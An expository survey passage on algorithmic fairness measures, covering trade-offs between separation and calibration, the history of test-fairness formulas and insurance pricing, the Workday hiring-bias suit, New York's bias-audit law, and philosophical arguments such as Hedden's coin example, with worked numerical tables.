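| Measure (λ₁, λ₂) | Group 1, both rules | Group 2, Rule I | Group 2, Rule II |
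|---|---|---|---|
| Separation (0, 1) | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.95 |
| Sufficiency (1, 0) | 1.25 and 1.25 | 2.00 and 1.06 | 1.25 and 1.05 |
| Halfway (½, ½) | 1 and 1 | 1.33 and 0.92 | 1 and 1 |
| Thorndike with converse (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1.60 and 0.85 | 1 and 1 |

Rule I satisfies separation but fails the compromise between separation and sufficiency, while Rule II passes the compromise without satisfying either. Whenever λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, a group with as many false positives as false negatives gets ratios of 1, however many errors there are. The employer could keep Rule I for group 1 and choose 20 people from group 2 by lottery. On average, it would hire 4 of group 2's qualified people and turn away the other 16, and the ratios would still be 12/12 and 72/72. A qualified applicant would have an 80% chance of a job in group 1 and a 20% chance in group 2.

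A formula halfway between two others may therefore fail to protect what either of them protects. At the extreme, if both numbers are 0, a procedure passes as long as it gets at least some decisions of each kind right. Hutchinson and Mitchell did not recommend a particular member of the family. They wanted researchers to think about how to reconcile parties with competing interests, and suggested the economics literature on fair division.

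### Item bias applied to models

Hutchinson and Mitchell noticed that machine learning had no equivalent of differential item functioning (DIF), which test makers use to find questions that equally able people from different groups answer differently. They suggested comparing the distribution of each feature X_i among people with the same score:

P(X_i | R = r, A = a).

A lender could check whether incomes differ between groups among people with a predicted 80% chance of repaying, but the result would be hard to interpret. Suppose the model adds up income and savings, and group 1 tends to have higher incomes while group 2 tends to have more savings. Incomes will then differ between groups among people with the same score, even though the model treats income the same way for everyone. On a test, a similar difference in answers to one question is more suspicious because all the questions are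 supposed to reflect the same ability.

The DIF formula has the same form as separation, but the similarity is limited. Testers usually have to estimate ability from the answers, including the one they are checking. A lender's target is normally a recorded yes or no, and the decision to lend is not used as evidence for it. DIF analysis also compares each question with the rest of the test, whereas separation compares decisions with an outcome outside the model. A model could satisfy separation while relying on a feature that means different things in different groups.

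Researchers have nevertheless begun to adapt item-bias methods to evaluate algorithms (Suk and Han, 2024). We can apply these methods to the opening example by treating the hiring decision as the answer to a question and being qualified as ability. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure combines the odds ratios for being hired among qualified and unqualified people into one. Under Rule I the combined ratio is 1. Under Rule II it is about 2.3, so an applicant from group 1 has more than twice the odds of being hired as an equally qualified applicant from group 2. The combined ratio doesn't show that the whole difference is among unqualified applicants, where the ratio is 4.75, compared with 1 among qualified applicants.

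### Why the first search ended

According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, the 1970s search for a fairness measure died out as researchers concentrated on identifying fairness unambiguously and lost touch with what the public, politicians and courts needed. Some of the evidence supports them. In 1969 the newly formed Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardised tests, which it said were used to deny people economic opportunities. In 1974 the NAACP demanded a moratorium wherever tests had not been corrected for cultural bias. Most of the formulas offered a better way to set cutoffs, which neither organisation was asking for.

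But lawyers and officials were becoming more interested in test statistics as the researchers lost interest. The four-fifths rule, race-norming and the Golden Rule settlement all came after 1976. Lawyers and officials mostly used simple comparisons of pass rates or rankings within groups instead of the formulas in the journals. The researchers also gave a different reason for stopping, which was that statistics could not settle a disagreement about values.

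Researchers turned to item bias instead. A test maker has little control over what colleges do with a score or how professors grade, but it controls the questions and has all the test takers' responses. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote a later researcher at the Educational Testing Service who described the change as a move to "relatively simple, less confounded" analyses. This suggests that the search ended partly because a related problem was easier. If so, closer contact with public concerns might not have kept it going. The sequence of events alone can't show which cause mattered most.

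### What a history from 1966 leaves out

A history that starts with the Civil Rights Act leaves out earlier attempts to settle disputes about fairness by calculation. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) traces such attempts to the seventeenth century. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat discussed how to divide the stakes fairly when players have to abandon a game of chance. Suppose two players stake 32 coins each, and the first to win three rounds takes all 64. They stop when one leads by two rounds to one. If they had played another round, the leader would either have won all 64 coins or been tied at 2–2 and fairly entitled to 32, so the leader should get the average, 48.

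This is a distant ancestor of Cleary's regression line, and Ochigame includes it only by defining an algorithm very broadly. The history of insurance is a much closer precedent. In 1881 the American life insurers Prudential and Metropolitan began to charge Black customers more than white customers for the same cover, and defended this by citing differences in average mortality. In 1884 Julius Chappelle, a Black state representative in Massachusetts, proposed a bill to forbid it. Opponents again cited death rates. Chappelle and his allies argued from what Black Americans' prospects could become, and the bill passed. Connecticut, Ohio, New York, Michigan and New Jersey later passed similar laws. The dispute was about what would now be called a difference in base rates, more than eighty years before Cleary's study.

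In the 1970s, while test researchers were comparing formulas, civil rights and feminist activists attacked insurers for setting prices by group. The industry replied with advertisements promoting "actuarial fairness", the principle that each person should pay for their own risk. Suppose 10% of drivers in one group and 5% in another have an accident each year, and every accident costs $1,000. Under actuarial fairness, the premiums would be $100 and $50. If the groups are the same size, an insurer could instead charge everyone $75, with each driver in the safer group paying $25 towards the other group's costs. The first scheme resembles calibration, because each premium matches the expected cost in the group that pays it. The second resembles independence, because premiums do not vary with group.

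Ochigame reports that by the early 1980s the insurance industry's campaign had effectively defeated efforts to pass a federal law requiring insurers to charge men and women the same prices. Similarly, in the 1970s the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac used claims of statistical objectivity to resist a proposed extension of anti-discrimination law that would have banned its scorecards.

These cases complicate Hutchinson and Mitchell's worry that technical definitions will lose political influence by straying from what the public thinks. In insurance, a technical definition gained influence because an industry with money at stake promoted it. Ochigame suspects that technology companies sponsor research on fairness measures for similar reasons, but he notes that the insurers equated fairness with accurate prediction, while most current researchers think the two may conflict. *The Fairness of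 Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022) likewise finds that some algorithmic biases renew old ones, while others reverse the earlier pattern.

### The suit against Workday

Hutchinson and Mitchell predicted that courts might soon start ruling on the fairness of models. The history of testing supported this prediction, but it gave no reason to expect that judges would use the researchers' formulas. In 1964 an Illinois examiner found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant who had taken a five-minute screening test. The state's Supreme Court found that Myart had passed, so it declined to rule on whether the test was fair.

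The most prominent current case could also end without an answer to that question. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed a claim of disparate impact, which concerns a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group more than others. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications.

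In May 2025 the court provisionally let people over 40 join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, the judge also allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday filed its opposition on November 10, and the hearing is on March 9, 2027.

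So far the parties are arguing mainly about facts needed to apply a fairness measure. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings. Workday calls itself a vendor "that made none of the decisions", because each employer chooses which features to switch on and whom to reject. It says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000 people. The data the parties exchanged contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The court does not yet know who made the decisions (D in the field's notation), which people have a score (R), or which group they belong to (A).

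Workday also points out that applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because accounts of rejections alone can't show whether the feature changed the rejection rate. Testing that would require comparing the gap in selection rates between older and younger applicants at employers with the feature to the gap at similar employers without it. If older applicants were selected at 67% of the younger rate with the feature and 83% without it, the feature would be a plausible cause of the larger gap.

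The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, and that employers made more than 27 million offers.

### Federal retreat and local audits

While this private suit has continued, the federal government has withdrawn from enforcing the disparate impact doctrine behind it. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told employers that algorithms must meet the same requirements as any other selection procedure, and that employers are responsible for systems they buy from vendors. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote disparate impact into employment law, and an executive order cannot repeal it. Rejected applicants can therefore still sue, but they have to find the money, data and experts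 themselves.

Some states and cities have moved the other way. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls it the strictest state rule on employers' liability.

New York City went further than most by choosing a formula. Its Local Law 144 requires employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. The audit reports an impact ratio for each group:

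impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group.

The four-fifths rule uses the same ratio, but New York's law sets no minimum, so the employer in the opening example could publish its 0.64 or 0.40 and keep using the tool. If a tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss large differences among high scorers. Suppose half of each group scores above the median, but everyone in the top tenth belongs to group 1. The impact ratio is 1, yet an employer that interviews only the top tenth will interview nobody from group 2.

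The city can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Mills contrasts these penalties with the state comptroller's December 2025 audit, which criticized the law's enforcement.

The impact ratio is a version of independence and does not use the target, so it does not measure whether a tool can identify good workers. A tool that scored applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that leaving out the target suits vendors, who advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never allowed independent audits of whether their products work. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that assesses applicants on video, adding a bookshelf to the background of the same recording greatly raised the score.

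### Which measures do lay people favour?

Hutchinson and Mitchell also warned that if technical definitions differed too much from public perceptions, researchers might struggle to find political support for using them. The COMPAS dispute suggests that definitions and perceptions can easily diverge. Narayanan observes that years of academic argument over whether unequal error rates matter had little effect on public perception. For most people, the racial gap that ProPublica reported was enough to make the tool seem unfair.

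Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked participants to compare algorithms that predicted either criminal risk or skin cancer. They chose each question based on the participant's earlier answers, to find the measure that best fitted that person's choices. Demographic parity fitted best in both settings, even after participants had heard about the more complicated measures. This result is awkward for researchers who consider demographic parity too crude because it ignores the target.

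Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, gave 502 online workers a choice between two models for deciding whether to grant bail. Each model equalised one property across racial groups and left another unequal. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but in every trade-off, a substantial minority strongly preferred the other model.

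In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2019), Saxena and colleagues asked people to divide loan money between two applicants with different repayment rates. The most popular principle was to divide it in proportion to those rates, so applicants with rates of 90% and 60% would get $30,000 and $20,000 of a $50,000 total. The researchers call this "calibrated fairness", but it isn't calibration within groups, and it doesn't correspond to any of the group measures.

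The answers differ at least partly because participants were asked different questions. Some saw a set of predictions, some chose between two flawed models, and some decided how to share a sum of money. In the small study mentioned earlier, where participants chose measures for particular features, counterfactual fairness came first. The experiments therefore don't support replacing the experts' favourite formula with the public's, but they suggest that an institution cannot expect broad agreement merely because it has satisfied a well-known measure. In the bail experiment, even when most participants considered a model fair and unbiased, they did not agree that it was preferable to a human judge.

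## Do the measures follow from any theory of fairness?

Neither experts nor the public agree on a measure, but a moral theory could still show which one is right. If fair treatment implied equal error rates, say, or calibrated scores, a developer would have a reason to choose that formula over the others. Since the COMPAS dispute, some philosophers and computer scientists have started from theories of equality and worked towards the formulas, while others have asked whether a fair procedure could violate them.

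### What political philosophy offers

Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy*, found that leading theories of why discrimination is wrong fit algorithms badly. According to one theory, discrimination is wrong because the decision-maker feels hostility or contempt. A program feels neither, though the people who built it or made the decisions it learned from may. According to another, discrimination is wrong because it judges individuals by generalisations about their group, as when an employer rejects a smoker because smokers are less productive on average. Every predictive model generalises like this, so the theory would condemn them all. It would also condemn an ordinary hiring test, because an employer can interpret a score only by generalising from other people who got it.

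Theories of equality were more useful, but Binns derived no formula from them. Michael Walzer held that different spheres of life have different principles of distribution, which would explain why people accept tests for jobs but not for voting. Equal opportunity might then suit hiring, while airport security might call for equal search rates even if base rates differ, so that no group feels singled out. Luck egalitarians would object to COMPAS's use of crime in a defendant's family or neighbourhood, which few defendants choose. But some people choose to stay in a dangerous neighbourhood to improve it, and that choice may deserve protection too. Other egalitarians want to know how the difference in base rates arose. Binns thought this history relevant to the COMPAS dispute but admitted it might not settle which measure to use. The data also lack much of what these theories require, such as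 a person's reasons for living somewhere. Binns concluded that "fairness" in machine learning is a "placeholder term for a variety of normative egalitarian considerations".

### Deriving formulas from equal opportunity

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, did derive formulas. They define a person's advantage V as

V = G − W,

where G is the benefit the person gets and W is the benefit the person deserves, counting only things for which we may hold people responsible. Their version of Rawls's fair equality of opportunity requires that, among equally deserving people, advantage has the same distribution in every group:

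P(V ≤ v | W = w, A = a) is the same for every group a.

If people deserve a positive decision exactly when their target is positive (W = Y), and their benefit is the decision itself (G = D), then the advantage D − Y varies only with D among people with the same Y. The condition then requires P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) to be equal across groups, which is equalized odds. Other assumptions about W and G give other measures.

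| Measure | What people deserve (W) | What they get (G) | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Their target, Y | The decision, D | Rawlsian |
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The decision, D | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | 1 if the decision is wrong, 0 if it is right | Rawlsian |
| Equal positive and negative predictive values | The decision, D | Their target, Y | Luck egalitarian |

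Each row has a weak premise. Heidari and colleagues warn that the target may reflect past injustice instead of what people deserve. Bail hearings raise a further problem because a defendant who will commit a crime next year has not yet done anything to deserve detention for it. Equal accuracy counts all errors as the same benefit, so it doesn't distinguish an overpaid employee from an underpaid one.

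The last row has the strangest premise, that a prediction shows what someone deserves. Heidari and colleagues defend it with the example of an online course in which students who fail an oral exam must wait a year to retake it. A program predicts from their study habits whether they will pass, and they use the prediction to decide when to take the exam. Students are responsible for how they study, and the benefit they get is the pass, not the prediction. Decisions by courts and lenders rarely fit this example, because the decision itself helps or harms the person.

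The derivation of this row also has a technical gap. It relies on the economist John Roemer's version of luck egalitarianism, which compares people who hold the same rank within their own groups. Suppose Alice and Anna, in one group, have five and three years of education, and Ben and Bob, in another, have seven and five. Alice's prospects should match Ben's, because each ranks first. Heidari and colleagues say that a yes-or-no prediction creates only two ranks, selected and rejected. But Rule II in the opening example hires half of group 1 and a fifth of group 2. Someone who ranks above 70% of their group is therefore hired in group 1 but rejected in group 2. Roemer's method would compare these two people, while predictive values compare hired people only with other hired people. The measure therefore follows from Roemer's theory only if selection rates are also equal.

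More generally, the method can justify almost any parity measure. If someone claimed that people deserve jobs in proportion to their height, the same steps would yield a "Rawlsian" requirement of equal hiring rates among people of equal height. Heidari and colleagues leave it to the public and to experts in each field to decide what people are responsible for. Their framework is more useful for exposing assumptions than for choosing between them. It also makes the impossibility results less troubling. Equalized odds and equal predictive values rest on different views of what people deserve, and since usually at most one of these views is acceptable, an institution needn't regret failing the other measure. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) also sorts measures by philosophical doctrine, and criticizes much of the field for "a naïve understanding of philosophical theories".

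Heidari and colleagues proposed their own measure, the average benefit of the worst-off group, which a developer should maximise while keeping prediction error within a limit. When they tested it on crime predictions for US neighbourhoods, an existing method that equalised errors left the disadvantaged group much worse off than their method did. They made up the formulas for benefit, so the experiment shows that equalising errors can hurt a disadvantaged group, but not how often it does.

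### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looked for a procedure that is plainly fair and checked which measures it violates. The argument has three premises:

1. If a measure is necessary for fairness, no perfectly fair predictor can violate it.
2. A certain predictor of coin tosses is perfectly fair.
3. That predictor can violate ten of the eleven measures that researchers have proposed, even when base rates are equal.

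It follows that none of the ten is necessary for fairness.

In the example, everyone receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes to a randomly chosen room, A or B. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It does not use the room, which has no effect on the coin. No other method can be expected to predict as well. Hedden therefore finds that the predictor is not unfair to anyone because of their room, which is the only kind of unfairness at issue.

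Suppose that 12 people in room A have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the tosses match the labels exactly, 9 + 1 people get heads in room A and 6 + 4 in room B. The base rate is 50% in each room, but all ten of the following measures differ between the rooms.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
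| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate / false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads / actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The last row is Thorndike's constant ratio from 1971, which Hedden takes from a 2017 paper on machine learning. Most of the gaps arise because the coins in room B have chances of heads closer to 0.5, which makes them harder to predict.

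Only calibration within groups holds in this example, because each label is the coin's true chance of heads. Hedden also gives a reason to require it. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance in one group and 50% in another, its value as evidence would depend on the person's group, which looks like treating people differently because of their group. But Hedden doesn't claim that calibration is sufficient for fairness, and requiring it can conflict with ignoring group membership. Suppose that the labels are missing, and we know only that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance. A calibrated predictor must then use people's rooms, which are their groups. Hedden would be inclined to allow this.

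### Are rooms like races?

The first premise is hard to deny and the third is arithmetic, so critics have mostly questioned what the coins can show about people. Nobody has been oppressed for being in room A, and a person's room does not shape their coin as race can shape someone's schooling or arrest record. Hedden concedes this but replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a measure is not necessary for fairness. The example also works with real borrowers, whose finances may reflect past injustice, if we score them with a perfectly calibrated model and assign them to rooms at random. The model could still violate the ten measures without treating anyone unfairly because of their room.

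A defender of equal error rates can instead claim only that fairness requires them when the groups are races in a society with a history of racial injustice. The example of the rooms can't refute this narrower claim, but the defender still has to argue for it.

Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply to Hedden written with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. Their claim, given in the subtitle, is that "morally distinct types of predictions necessitate different fairness constraints". One difference between the types is that the label on a coin gives the chance for that coin, whereas a defendant's risk score is based on what other people with similar records did.

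Other critics question the special status of calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that we don't regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. In *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove that in many settings a model trained only for accuracy ends up approximately calibrated within groups. Requiring calibration, the one measure Hedden doesn't reject, may therefore seldom force a developer to change anything.

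### What a calibrated score means for one person

People often explain calibration by saying that a score "means the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose a tool gives a score of 8 to the same number of people in each of eight categories, and the following shares turn out positive.

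| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The average is 80% for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, so at this score the tool is calibrated by race and by age. But the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her chance is 80% if we classify her by race or age, 67.5% if we classify her by sex, and 70% if we use all three. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration by race shows what Emily's score means only if race is the right way to classify her, and someone would have to argue for that.

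Calibrating the tool for more groups helps but doesn't remove the difficulty. If the tool makes any mistakes, we can always define a group of only the people it was wrong about, and the tool won't be calibrated for that group. Hu adds that anyone who could find the right reference class for each person could look up that person's probability and would no longer need the assurance that calibration offers.

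This objection shows how much the coin example assumes, since each of Hedden's coins is labeled with the right probability. Calibration is still useful, though. If a score of 8 means 80% for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants, the tool has an error that its developer should fix, even if neither figure is right for a particular defendant. Hu leaves open that calibration could matter for a reason like this. A condition weaker than calibration may also be enough. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose Spanning, which every calibrated score satisfies and which can hold together with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

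### Error rates and the spread of risk

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argued in 2018 that error rates are a poor guide to fairness because they depend on how risk is spread within each group. Suppose a court knows each defendant's true risk of a new arrest and detains everyone whose risk is above 50%.

| Risk | Group 1: defendants | Of these, no new arrest | Group 2: defendants | Of these, no new arrest |
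|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 8 | 40 | 32 |
| 40% | 40 | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| 60% | 40 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| 80% | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |

Each group has 100 members and a base rate of 50%. The court treats people with the same risk identically, yet the false positive rate is 18/50, or 36%, in group 1 and 12/50, or 24%, in group 2. More people in group 1 are near the cutoff, where mistakes are common.

The court could equalise the rates by also detaining the ten people in group 2 whose risk is 40%. Both rates would then be 36%, but the forty people in group 1 with the same risk would go free. Corbett-Davies and Goel think a fair court should treat borderline cases the same in every group, which was also Einhorn and Bass's rule for employers in 1971. They call this problem infra-marginality, because error rates also depend on people far from the borderline. In the talk abstract *Measuring Fraud and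 Fairness*, Goel says it is often preferable to treat similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate estimates available. He doesn't think calibration guarantees fair decisions either.

One reply is that the spread of estimated risk depends on what the court knows. Suppose the court obtains better records for the forty people in group 1 at 60%, and finds that twenty of them have a risk of 90% and twenty a risk of 30%. It would then detain only the twenty at 90% and the ten at 80%, and group 1's false positive rate would fall from 36% to 8%. The original gap was a sign that the court knew too little about group 1. Institutions may often know too little about disadvantaged people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness*, David Gray Grant argues that a poor person who would repay a loan may have no way to show it, because lenders see mainly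 the features that poor people share. The reply gives an institution a reason to investigate unequal error rates and look for better information, but it does not justify detaining ten people in group 2 to make the rates match.

### Equal evidence and equal care

*Algorithmic Fairness* sorts most of these positions by how they interpret the principle of treating like cases alike. On epistemic views, scores should be equally good evidence, or equally accurate, for every group. On equal-care views, an institution should take the same care over mistakes about every group, and whether it does so depends on how it uses the scores. If COMPAS scores determined who received housing help instead of who stayed in jail, the extra false positives among Black defendants would benefit them.

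Benjamin Eva, like Hedden, takes an epistemic view, but rejects calibration as a requirement. Eva's own measure, base rate tracking, requires differences between groups' average scores to match the differences between their base rates:

E[R | A = a] − E[R | A = b] = P(Y = 1 | A = a) − P(Y = 1 | A = b).

As Hu recounts, Eva imagines an insurer that scores drivers by credit rating alone. The four categories are the same size.

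| | Score | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 5% | 3.75% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 3.75% |
| Old, good credit | 5% | 2.5% |
| Old, bad credit | 10% | 5% |

The scores are not calibrated by age, because a score of 5% corresponds to a risk of 3.75% for the young and 2.5% for the old. At a score of 10%, the old have the higher risk. Both age groups have an average risk of 3.75% and an average score of 7.5%, so Eva considers the insurer fair to both. Hu doubts it. An old driver with good credit gains nothing from the generous treatment of old drivers with bad credit, and the insurer divides young drivers by a credit rating that doesn't predict their risk. The measure is also weak because it compares only averages, so the insurer could shuffle the scores at random within each age group and still pass.

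Eva also thinks it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if they aren't. *Algorithmic Fairness* offers airport security as a counterexample, since sending everyone's bags through the scanner seems fair even though some passengers pose more risk than others.

Base rates can also depend on how institutions treat people. Patty and Penn, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, note that fairness measures usually take people's traits as fixed, while economists study how people decide whether to acquire skills. Suppose that training costs a worker 10 and a job is worth 50. If training raises the chance of a job from 20% to 80% for people in group 1, it is worth 30 to them, so they train. If employers distrust group 2 and training raises its members' chance only from 5% to 20%, it is worth 7.5 to them, so they don't. Group 2 is then less skilled, and a score that rates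 its members lower can be calibrated and match the base rates exactly.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that predictive parity helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, but fairness usually concerns what the judge does. Hellman therefore looks at the balance between false positives and false negatives. In ProPublica's data, the number of false positives divided by the number of false negatives is 1.5 for Black defendants and 0.76 for white defendants. Dividing the rates instead gives 1.6 and 0.49. Either way, the tool erred towards caution with Black defendants and leniency with white defendants.

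Unequal ratios could mean that someone considered the wrongful detention of a Black defendant less serious, but they can also arise without such a judgment. The coin predictor used one cutoff for everybody, and its ratios were still 3 and 1. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that an earlier injustice is being compounded, not as unfair in themselves. Hellman's preferred remedy is to make the tool more accurate, even if it has to use race. Unstable housing, for example, may predict new crimes better for white defendants than for Black ones, and a tool that knew defendants' race could count it only where it improves the prediction.

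Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2025) arrive at a similar measure for different reasons. According to *Algorithmic Fairness*, they think that fairness requires an institution to care equally about each group, and they take a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unequal care. This avoids a weakness of theories that treat discrimination as hostility, since an institution can care too little about a group without being hostile to it. But the ratio is still indirect evidence of care, for the reason the coins illustrate.

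Robert Long starts with the costs of mistakes. In the account that *Algorithmic Fairness* gives, Long holds that an institution should value the risk and cost of error equally for each group, and should set different cutoffs if mistakes cost one group more. A court that wants to minimise total cost should detain someone whose risk exceeds

cost of wrongful detention / (cost of wrongful detention + cost of wrongful release).

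If the two costs are equal, the cutoff is 50%. If wrongful detention costs people in group 1 twice as much, perhaps because they are more likely to lose their jobs, the cutoff for them rises to 67%. From group 1 in the table of defendants above, the court would then detain only the ten people at 80%. Group 1's false positive rate would fall to 4%, while group 2's would stay at 24%. So weighing the costs of error doesn't lead to equal error rates, and here it replaces one gap in false positive rates with a larger one in the other direction. People will also dispute the costs, as with Petersen and Novick's utilities from 1976.

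Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. *Algorithmic Fairness* reports that they accept that this reason to care about accuracy depends on the groups' actual history and does not hold "in every logically possible world". That supplies some of the argument missing from the narrower claim about races. If past injustice explains why a model works badly for a group, someone content to use it anyway reinforces that injustice. The word "unreasonably" leaves a good deal to judgement, but no more than most legal standards do.

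Fabian Beigang tries to avoid the conflict between measures by comparing only matched pairs of people from different groups who are alike in every other relevant respect. Suppose the employer in the opening example can form 20 pairs in which both people are qualified and 50 in which neither is. The base rates are now equal, at 20 in 70. If Rule I's error rates stay the same among the matched people, it hires 16 qualified and 10 unqualified people from each group, so it satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity. Rule II now fails both. About 86% of its hires from group 2 are qualified, compared with 62% of those from group 1.

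Matching therefore favours Rule I, but it leaves out 30 qualified people from group 1 and 30 unqualified people from group 2, who account for the whole difference in base rates. It also assumes that one can separate race or sex from everything else about a person. *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann deny this. They argue that if society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, then having a mathematics degree is part of what it means to be male, and matching people on their degrees removes some of what the employer wanted to examine. Naftali Weinberger replies that one can still study the effects of the signals others use to recognise someone's race or sex.

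Applying each account to Hedden's two rooms shows how they are related.

| Account | What should match across groups | The coin predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Hedden | What each score is worth as evidence | Passes |
| Eva | Gap in average scores and gap in base rates | Passes, since the average score is 0.5 in both rooms |
| Hellman; Babic and Johnson King | Ratio of false positives to false negatives | Looks suspicious until one learns how it works |
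| Long | Weight given to the costs of error | Passes if mistakes cost the same in both rooms |
| Lazar and Stone | Accuracy, if the worse-off group could have better predictions | Passes, since neither room is disadvantaged and nobody can improve the predictions |
| Beigang | Error rates and predictive values among matched pairs | No verdict, since no label occurs in both rooms |

None of the accounts in the table implies that the predictor is unfair once its workings are known. Hedden's example is therefore a strong objection to the view that equal error rates are always necessary, but it gives no reason to prefer calibration to the other accounts. Choosing among them requires looking at cases with real disadvantage, unequal harms or missing information, which the example deliberately leaves out.

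### Complaints that no comparison captures

*Algorithmic Fairness* also lists complaints of Feinberg's non-comparative kind. A person may object that a prediction is inaccurate, that it rests on generalisations about a group, that no human made the decision or that nobody can explain it. Suppose several borrowers named Jamila happen to have defaulted in a lender's data, and the lender's model learns to reject anyone with that name. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that such an arbitrary rule can become a moral problem if it shuts someone out of an important opportunity, but is not one in itself. If every lender uses the same model, or trains its own on the same data, a creditworthy woman named Jamila can't borrow from any of them. The lenders' selection rates, error rates and predictive values could still be equal for every race and both sexes.

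## What a measure measures

A developer who has chosen a theory of fairness and a formula for it still has to calculate the formula from records. Court records list arrests rather than crimes, and personnel files list supervisors' ratings rather than the quality of the work. The formula may also omit part of what the theory means by fairness. Social scientists face both problems whenever they measure something they can't observe directly, and they have developed ways to check for them.

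### Inferring what nobody can observe

Jacobs and Wallach want computer scientists to borrow these checks. They treat fairness as a construct, the social scientists' word for a notion such as intelligence that nobody can observe and that researchers infer from things they can. Every such inference rests on assumptions. Even with height, which we can observe, a measurement is the true height plus an error:

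ĥ = h + ε.

If the errors average zero, repeating the measurement brings the average closer to h. But both sexes exaggerate their height on dating websites, and men exaggerate more. Averaging a million profiles would still overstate the difference between men and women, because these errors don't average zero.

Fairness is harder to measure because there is no ruler to check a result against and people disagree about what they are measuring. Jacobs and Wallach therefore ask anyone who uses a fairness measure to state which understanding of fairness it represents. They describe one check of reliability and seven of validity, and illustrate them mostly with tools that score people. The same checks work on a fairness measure, such as the gap between two groups' true positive rates for the employer in the opening example. Equal opportunity requires that gap to be zero.

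### Eight checks on one measure

A measure has test-retest reliability if repeated measurements agree while the thing measured stays the same. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The employer's measure has a milder form of this problem. Suppose every qualified applicant in either group has an 80% chance of a job. With 50 qualified people in group 1 and 20 in group 2, chance alone produces a gap of more than 10 percentage points in about one year in three.

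Face validity means that a measure's results look plausible. An employer that hires 80% of one group's qualified applicants and 20% of the other's has a gap of 60 percentage points, and nearly everyone would expect it to score badly on a fairness measure. Jacobs and Wallach consider such evidence necessary but weak.

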